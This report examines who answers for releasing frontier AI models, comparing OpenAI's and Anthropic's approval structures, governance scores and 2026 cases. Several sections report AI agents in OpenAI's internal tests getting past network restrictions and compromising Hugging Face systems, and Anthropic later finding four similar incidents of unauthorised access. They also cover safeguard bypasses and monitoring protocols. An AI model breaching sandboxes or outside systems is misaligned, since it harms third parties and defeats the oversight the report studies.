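# Who answers for releasing a frontier AI model: personal responsibility and its diffusion among approvers

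## What is a release decision, and what does it mean to answer for one?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system close to the limit of what developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can currently build. The release decision is the choice to make the model available outside the company that developed it, together with any conditions and limits. People inside the company first have to agree that the model is safe enough. Engineers test it, advisers weigh the results, an executive gives the go-ahead, and directors may review what the executive did. An approver is anyone whose agreement the company requires before a release, or whose agreement colleagues expect in practice. If the model later helps someone cause serious harm, it can be hard to tell which of these people should answer for having released it.

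Most large developers set out their rules in a safety framework, a published document on how they assess severe risks and choose safeguards. These rules may describe a process without identifying the people in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25% for reporting its governance structure. Its framework had three fairly clear stages ("plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide"), but the developer had not specified which bodies take part in them.

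### One model, from training to release

A fictional developer finishes training a model in January and hopes to sell access to it in March. The order of events in this example follows the usual stages of risk management, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes them.

The company's own programmers start using the model straight away. This is internal deployment, which means use by the developer's own staff and systems, often well before any release. Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about how they decide on releases. Some researchers suspect that many companies have no real procedure for it. Harm can begin during internal use, too early for a review held only before release to prevent it. Rosenbacke,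 Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

**Capability tests.** The head of evaluations and a team of researchers try to find out what dangerous things the model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. They choose which dangers to test, how hard to push the model, and what result would worry them. In our example they have three weeks, and they skip long unsupervised runs because those take too long. The company may also hire outside evaluators, who may notice risks the team overlooked. But Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which testers who could see only a model's outputs missed risks, and early audits in which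 the developer picked the auditor, paid for the work and set its scope.

**The safeguards report.** A safeguards lead and her engineers train the model to refuse certain requests, build filters and plan how to monitor customers. She then has to judge how much protection is enough. Determined users eventually get past most defences. One public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. So she can report how much effort an attack took in testing, but she can't promise that nobody will succeed.

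**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after safeguards. A head of risk compares it with limits the company set in advance, which at most developers are levels of dangerous capability. If the remaining risk is too high, engineers add safeguards and the assessment starts again. This comparison requires judgement. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin that European guidance calls for, an allowance for weak tests or safeguards that later fail. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately, and there is no settled method for adding the risks up or deciding whether one unacceptable risk should block the whole model.

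A committee of senior researchers, security staff and lawyers reads the three reports. It can recommend that the company delay the release, start with a few trusted customers, offer the model only through the company's own servers, or let anyone download it. In this company the committee can only advise, so it has no stop authority, which is the power to halt a release without anyone else's agreement.

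**The executive decision.** The chief executive does have that power. He reads a two-page summary and weighs the committee's advice against the launch date, the cost of delay and what competitors are doing. He approves a launch to all paying customers.

The board's directors hear about the release at their next quarterly meeting. They can question the chief executive or even replace him, but by then the model has been on sale for a month.

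Formally, the chief executive made the decision. But Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor, can make it almost inevitable. Suppose that during testing in February the model reached a website it should not have been able to access. A junior engineer attributed this to a faulty network setting and logged it as minor. Only major incidents go into the safeguards report, so neither the committee nor the chief executive heard of it. The engineer's label removed the best reason to delay the release, even though she didn't approve anything.

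Real classifications can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until after an audit in July.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells it. The captain was responsible for his passengers because of his role, for the wreck because he caused it, and for his actions because he was sane. He was also legally responsible for the loss because a court could make him pay. All four meanings applied to one man, which is why ordinary speech can use one word for them.

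In a company, the chief executive may hold authority that the people doing the work lack. For a release, it helps to distinguish who has the task, who has the authority, who has to explain the decision, and who is liable to a penalty. If a criminal gets past the model's filters and uses it to attack a hospital's network, the person who has to explain the release may not be the one liable to a penalty.

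| Meaning of "responsible" | Person in the example |
|---|---|
| Having the task | The safeguards lead, who built the filters |
| Having the authority | The chief executive, who approved the launch |
| Having to explain | The head of policy, whom legislators call to a hearing |
| Being liable to a penalty | The compliance director, who signed the company's statement to its regulator |

The safeguards lead knew the filters' weak points but could not delay the launch. The chief executive could have delayed it, but he never read the detailed results. At the hearing, the head of policy can describe the procedure but can't really say why the company went ahead, because she had no part in the decision. The compliance director risks a fine over a document other people drafted. Each of them can truthfully say that someone else was, in some sense, responsible.

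Having to explain a decision is easily confused with facing a penalty for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to an account, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information, but he also counts informal consequences, such as public questioning that ends a career. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly write that "the name is decoration" if a record of who decided can change nothing.

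In practice, one can exist without the other, so separate terms are useful. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision, whether or not a penalty can follow. Personal liability is an individual's own legal exposure to fines, bans, damages or prosecution, separate from the company's. An accountable person is a named individual who has authority over the decision and must also answer for it afterwards. That person need not have done the technical work. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may be made to answer because of their rank, their money or their ability to give an explanation. Rank is a sensible reason if authority comes with it. The compliance director in the example has a senior title but no say over the launch, so punishing her would do little to make the next launch more careful.

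### Many hands, and diffused responsibility

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the usual responses, blaming whoever was in charge or blaming everyone collectively, both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed instead to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

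Thompson later used these tests in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) to assess the excuses that people in organisations tend to give. All of these excuses could come up after a bad release.

"If I hadn't signed, someone else would have" is often true in a company, where one manager can stand in for another. But if it excuses one approver, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts a person as a cause if the outcome would have depended on their act had nobody been available to replace them. "I didn't know" fails when the person should have expected mistakes of that kind. A chief executive who allows three weeks for testing should expect gaps in the tests, even if he could not have guessed which ones. "I had no choice" usually means that all the options were unpleasant. Our chief executive may have felt that he had to launch something in March, but he could have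 launched to fewer customers.

Thompson admits that this method has a limit, since the harm may be far larger than the individual faults combined, even after investigators have given everyone a fair share of blame. He proposes covering the remainder by making particular people responsible for overseeing and correcting the organisation's design, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. He concedes the irony that this creates more hands.

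Other philosophers define the problem more strictly. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) treats it as a gap in how responsibility is distributed. A later book by van de Poel and others, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a situation in which the group can reasonably be held responsible but none of its members can. If investigators can't work out who labelled the February incident as minor because nobody kept the log, a better log would solve that. But they might trace every step and find that each person acted reasonably on what he or she knew, although the company as a whole should not have released the model. Better records would not fill that gap in responsibility, though a better-designed process might have prevented it.

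Software makes harms harder to trace. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, update her account for machine learning. One group chooses the data, another trains the model and a third monitors it, and any of them may be reusing components that strangers built. A harmful flaw could come from any stage or from several together. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

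Diffusion of responsibility is a different idea, although the two often appear together. It means that each person feels less responsible, or makes less effort, when several people could act. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* describes a version of this in problems such as climate change, where each contribution becomes smaller and harder to single out as the number of people grows, and people come to feel that what they do has no effect. *Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI in medicine, uses the term more loosely for the spreading of responsibility across several parties, which leaves a gap only if people manage it badly.

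The claim that approvers feel less responsible at the time is psychological, while the claim that nobody can identify the responsible person afterwards is institutional. Either can be true without the other. For example, a committee might agonise over a model but keep no minutes, and a chief executive might sign every release but barely read the files because he trusts that six other people have. Naming an accountable person directly addresses the institutional problem. Whether it also makes people more careful depends on how they behave in groups, which only experiments and experience can show.

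Investigators may also know who was at fault and choose not to say. Thompson gives the example of the 9/11 Commission, which interviewed hundreds of people, wrote a 567-page report and deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission.

### Why releases are a hard case

Many organisations have the problem of many hands, but AI releases add difficulties of their own, starting with the evidence. Nuclear engineers have established ways of modelling how an accident might unfold, but Ziosi and colleagues call risk modelling for frontier AI nascent. For rare, very severe events, there may be no past cases to learn from. Two competent approvers can therefore read the same results and disagree without either being careless. Developers can also use this uncertainty as an excuse after a failure. Cooper and colleagues warn that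 developers can present errors as unavoidable in statistical systems when the real cause was negligence.

Competition pushes companies toward release. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each company can slow only its own work. A company that pauses may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Large financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If an individual approver says no, her colleagues see the missed launch the same day, but they can't see an accident that her refusal prevented.

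Most dangerous releases may cause no visible harm for years, or ever, so a reckless approval can look just like a careful one. This is a good reason to judge approvers by how they decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers check whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Approvers who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly could then use the record in their defence. The researchers acknowledge that theory does not establish that this would work.

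How a model is released determines how much anyone can do about a mistake. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can later add safeguards, restrict access or switch the model off, although none of this undoes harm already done. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. People can copy the weights, alter them and remove the safeguards. The developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall the copies, so an approver with doubts about publishing the weights has to act on those doubts before the release.

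## Who signs off on a release at each major developer?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on releasing a model or delegates it. A group of senior staff advises, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic gave a dedicated officer the job of approving releases, under a policy it replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also publish safety frameworks, but researchers who compared twelve of these documents found that most left it unclear who had the final say.

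### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger considerably worse, for instance by helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger. The framework concerns only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

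OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews each release that falls under the framework. Its members read a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the safeguards work, and judge how much risk remains. They can recommend the release or ask for more evidence about the safeguards. If they find the safeguards too weak, they can propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the danger.

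The advisory group assesses risk and sends every recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it can't block a release, even by withholding its view.

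Suppose the group reviews a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. It concludes that users could get past the filters too easily and recommends offering the model only to vetted laboratories. The chief executive thinks the filters are good enough for a general launch. OpenAI has promised not to release a model at the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive also makes the final decision about what is sufficient. He could therefore launch the model to everyone and maintain that he had followed the framework.

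The chief executive, or a designated person, also appoints the group's members and its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the position to rotate. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. Leadership could therefore decline to reappoint an adviser who had frustrated it by repeatedly recommending delays, although the rules are not evidence that it has ever done so.

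There is a reasonable case for giving an advisory group no veto. If the group could block a release, a chief executive could blame its members for approving a bad one, and each member could blame the others. When one person decides, it is easier to know whom to question. That person can also act quickly when new evidence shows that a model is more dangerous than anyone thought. In OpenAI's fast-track procedure for such cases, the advisory group reviews the matter urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

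The chief executive has the final say, but the advisers have some influence. They approve the threat models, descriptions of how a capability could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. The chief executive may never hear about a danger that is missing from these models. The advisers may also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though some sensitive information may be withheld. A chief executive who overrode the group would therefore leave a record that colleagues could ask about.

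Leadership also controls changes to the framework. The group reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual procedure, ending with the chief executive. OpenAI may also require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework attributes the judgement about risk only to "we", without naming a person or group.

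Rules for internal deployment are less consistent. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before the external release of a model at the High threshold in biology. For a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it widely inside the company. At the Critical threshold in any category, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

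### What OpenAI's board can do

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports about them. If necessary, the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action, which could include holding back a model the chief executive had approved. The framework doesn't require the committee or the board to examine a model before launch, so the directors' power is most useful when leadership briefs them early.

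The committee's place in the company became more important when OpenAI reorganised its ownership in 2025. California's attorney general had investigated the plans for a year and a half. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of the business, so the nonprofit's directors review safety decisions made by executives of the business.

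*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its new model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed the model under the existing framework and classified it as the first model to reach that threshold. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts between 7 October and 9 November. Version 2, from April 2025, is therefore still the best public guide to who decides, but it may soon be replaced.

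OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, describes the advisers' role more loosely. Staff may review their determinations with the advisory group at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Under version 2, the group reviews every release that the framework covers. The word "may" could signal a smaller role for the group or just be loose wording in a summary for general readers.

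### Two companies, and no named person

OpenAI wrote a second governance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

Its section on responsibility assigns compliance with California's frontier AI law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the relevant risks for European purposes. The section mentions no individual or executive office. It refers readers back to the decision rules in the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs releases.

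The document names executives who can propose amendments to it, but it names no office that approves a model. Those executives are the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership can also propose changes. OpenAI's legal department oversees the amendment process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and OpenAI publishes the reasons for them within 30 days.

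The wording on approval is vaguer still, because OpenAI doesn't specify who approves a model. It says only that if the residual risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use. The company does commit to recording why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that conclusion. This record would help an investigator reconstruct the reasoning, but it might not identify who made the judgment.

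It makes sense to give legal duties to companies, because a company outlasts its executives and can usually pay a larger penalty. But a member of the public who wants to know why OpenAI released a particular model has to use the older framework to trace the decision to the chief executive, and neither document shows whether the chief executive decided personally or delegated the decision.

California also directed its claims at organisations when it sued over the attack on Hugging Face in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, the business OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 "Does", legal placeholders for parties the state may name later. Neither named organisation is among the companies to which OpenAI assigned responsibility in its governance framework.

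### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant decisions about training and releasing models. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer, by far the highest mark among the twelve developers.

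The officer and the chief executive reach conclusions about a model, and Anthropic then asks for feedback on them. It has no standing committee like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The researchers therefore gave Anthropic 10% for its advisory arrangements and OpenAI 90%.

On paper, Anthropic's officer has more power over a release than OpenAI's advisers, because the officer approves it and the advisers only make recommendations. But that power makes it harder for the officer to be an independent critic. An officer who helped approve a release has a personal reason to play down evidence against it that appears later. Risk managers in other industries often separate a first line, which makes decisions, from a second line, which advises and challenges the first. The researchers couldn't tell which line the officer belonged to, or whether the officer was responsible for every AI risk.

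The officer has stop authority if a launch can't go ahead without the officer's approval. If the chief executive can launch a model over the officer's objection, the officer is closer to a senior adviser, whatever the policy calls the role. The researchers found that most frameworks leave veto rights unclear, which is especially important for a company that involves two people in reaching the same conclusion.

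Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive summaries of the company's evaluations. The Trust is a separate body whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors. Directors can use the summaries to question a release, and trustees can consider the company's safety record when choosing directors, though that is a slow way to influence a release. Anthropic also committed to giving summaries to its staff and the public, and to sharing information with government bodies.

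Anthropic's policy contained firmer commitments about training than about models already on sale. If safeguards fell short, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models. For released models, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", with withdrawal as a last resort. For models that needed its stronger ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted level of risk. Setting the test in advance makes it easier to judge an approver later, because nobody can choose a more convenient one after seeing the results.

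Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after the researchers had finished their assessment, so their account of the officer's role may differ from the rules now in force. The researchers did not score Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, because they considered the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) |
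|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff prepare two reports; the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk | The company, with some input from outside experts |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | No standing committee; the company seeks feedback on the conclusions |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves; the chief executive shares in the conclusions |
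| Who can overrule | The board | Unclear; the board and the Trust receive summaries |
| Office named | Chief executive | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If they disagree | The chief executive prevails over the advisers, unless the board steps in | Unclear whether the officer can block the chief executive |

### How the other developers compare

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it described it in exemplary detail. They gave lower marks to phrases such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments.

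Governance made up a quarter of the overall score. The researchers looked for clear decision-making, people whose job was to advise and challenge management, and internal and external audits. They also considered board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and how openly it reported on all this. One researcher did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

The median governance score was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. The researchers calculated that a developer would score 75% on governance if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion. The gap between this figure and the median was larger than in any other part of the assessment. One explanation they offer is that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas the science of analysing AI risks is still immature. If so, the difficulty of the science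 doesn't excuse a developer's weak approval structure.

Eight of the twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it properly. Microsoft, for example, has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the researchers found the officer's duties poorly defined.

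| Developer | Governance overall | Risk owners | Executive risk officer | Rules for deciding whether to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 49% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 25% or less | 0% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 21% | 25% or less | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 25% or less | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 25% or less | 0% | 50% or more |

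A risk owner is personally responsible for managing one particular risk. Microsoft did best on this criterion because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. Unlike a risk officer for the whole company, the executive who owns the cybersecurity risk could be fully answerable for it without being responsible for a biological one, so someone above her has to decide whether the model as a whole is safe enough.

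Meta scored 25% for having a management risk committee because it refers to a specific leadership team. It also commits clearly to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters Meta has described. A model that only matched what was already available might not trigger the commitment. The researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors' models could allow standards to fall across the industry.

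xAI sets a vague test for a drastic step. It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An executive who left the system running would not have broken this commitment, since the company only said that it might act. Google DeepMind also relies heavily on discretionary wording, for example about updating its safeguards if it considers that necessary. Such wording lets a company adapt when the evidence is uncertain. It also makes it hard for anyone outside to show that an approver did something wrong.

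G42 is the only one of the twelve with a properly described management committee for AI risk. It lists the members by office: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The researchers gave it 90% for this and disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. An outsider can find out which four people to question, but it may still be unclear who was responsible for a particular decision.

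In the study, ten of the twelve developers scored 50% or more for their rules on deciding whether to go ahead, and the researchers credit the best of them with specifying who decides and on what basis. Yet they also conclude that most frameworks leave final decision and veto rights unclear. Both findings can be true if a company describes its normal procedure but doesn't explain what happens when people disagree. A rule that senior leaders approve a release after reviewing the evidence works while they all agree, but if one of them objects, outsiders can't tell whether the release should stop. OpenAI is more explicit, since its chief executive can clearly overrule its advisers.

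### When the text and the practice differ

OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group because the group has the detailed list of duties that the researchers were looking for. The score doesn't measure how much the group's advice influences the chief executive, who appoints its members and can act without them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that its criteria test whether a framework describes a process, and that a company could score well even if the process was badly designed or too permissive.

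The scores may also be too low for some companies. A developer might have a risk officer who regularly stops launches but not mention her in its framework. The researchers considered only the frameworks, not other publications or internal practice, because they think companies should state such commitments publicly. This is a fair test of what a company has promised, but a low score is weaker evidence of how carefully its staff make decisions.

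Companies can also break their promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

The rankings can change with the evidence used. In this study Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI researchers attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, of which Meta's framework contains more. They admit that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage should score 25% or 50%, and they publish their reasons for every mark so that readers can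 check them.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains. If the newspaper was right, the people supplying evidence to the advisers and the chief executive had changed while the published approval process stayed the same.

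Independent auditors with access to the company could help settle such questions. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal models, documents and staff. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

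These assessors could give the advisory group and the chief executive better evidence, and OpenAI says that public reports will follow. But the work ITPro describes covers the models and their safeguards. To find out who really decides whether to release a model, an auditor would also need to see what the advisers recommended, what the chief executive read before approving the launch, and when the board's committee heard about it.

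## What happened when release approvals were put to the test?

In 2026, OpenAI delayed one frontier model and shelved another, Anthropic held back some of its launches, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. For each case we can ask whose approval the developer needed, what evidence the approvers had, who objected, who decided, who explained the decision publicly, and whether anyone faced consequences. Companies publish much of their test evidence, but outsiders see almost nothing of internal objections and can easily identify who decided only when that person worked for the government.

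### Earlier cases at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a company spokesperson replied that its practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that it was not very fair to say testing had been reduced. The spokesperson did not say how long the testers had.

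Days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, weeks before publishing a safety report that called the tool a frontier model. Someone at OpenAI must have decided which products counted as frontier models, but it is not clear who. That decision determined what evidence the public saw and when.

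OpenAI told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months and was in charge of judging which safeguards were necessary. The framework it published that day did not list the group's members. An unnamed former employee complained that even staff could not easily find out what the company had promised or who was working on it. If this one person's recollection is accurate, colleagues would have struggled to notice when an approver broke a promise.

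In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would delay publishing a model's weights, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests. It was the model's second delay. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* quotes his post, which said he did not yet know how long the tests would take. Altman had formal authority over the release and answered for it publicly, but he wrote "we" throughout, so it is unclear whether he or his advisers first asked for more time.

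### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, a model with stronger cybersecurity skills. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It is unclear from coverage of the launch who at Anthropic gave the final approval.

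Before the launch, Anthropic arranged thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. AIxploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5* lists the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute among the testers, and reports that nobody found a general way to defeat the safeguards. AIxploria is a website about AI tools, so it is a weak source for what the government did. If its account is right, officials had a chance to see some of the evidence before the release and objected only afterwards.

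On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed high safety standards. Two days later, the government reversed one of Anthropic's releases without having published any such standards.

The order arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday. It was an export control, a restriction on giving foreigners access to sensitive technology, and it barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. In the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,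 Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

TechCentral traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had got past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

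Officials and Anthropic may have been answering different questions. It would have been reasonable for an official to worry that a safeguard had failed within days of the launch, and for Anthropic to argue that the failure gave attackers little they didn't already have. With a published standard, both would have known which question mattered.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, saying the company no longer needed a licence. In return, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick explained the decision publicly in a short statement, saying the government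 had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic described a negotiation with no rules, protocol or playbook.

We therefore know who made this decision, but not what test they applied. The known harm fell on Anthropic and its customers, who lost access for 18 days. The coverage gives no sign that any individual suffered consequences for either the launch or the suspension.

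The government had also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That June, a former White House staff member argued in Hyperdimensional's commentary *What Should Be Done* that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had turned into a licensing system. The writer claimed that nobody knew the requirements for a licence, not even the administration, which had few people with experience of frontier AI. The writer also predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard.

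That prediction was too strong, since Lutnick cleared Fable 5 within weeks. The complaint about missing requirements has proved more accurate. In early August, Axios reported that officials had just briefed selected companies on a framework for reviewing models, but the companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would do it, or what would count as a sufficient risk to national security.

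A government that can stop a release is in practice another approver. It may catch dangers that a company has a financial reason to overlook. But the government and the company could then blame each other for a bad release, just as a company and its own advisers could if the advisers had a veto.

### A warning in May, understood in July

During the same months, OpenAI had an early warning of the Hugging Face incident. Its engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but understood it only after the July audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up.

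OpenAI had begun offering GPT-5.6 to its first partners by the end of June, between those two dates. Whoever approved that release could not have weighed a danger that nobody at the company had yet recognised. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, so the approvers might have made the same decision even if they had known about the danger. But OpenAI bases this claim on tests it ran itself after the incident.

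OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains the delay. The company had focused its monitoring on the activities it thought riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. We don't know whom the engineers told in May or whether a manager dismissed their concern.

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alarm. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff who don't understand a warning now have a reason to stop, whereas in May work continued while the warning's meaning was unclear. OpenAI has not shown outsiders how often its staff pause work under this rule.

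After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth.

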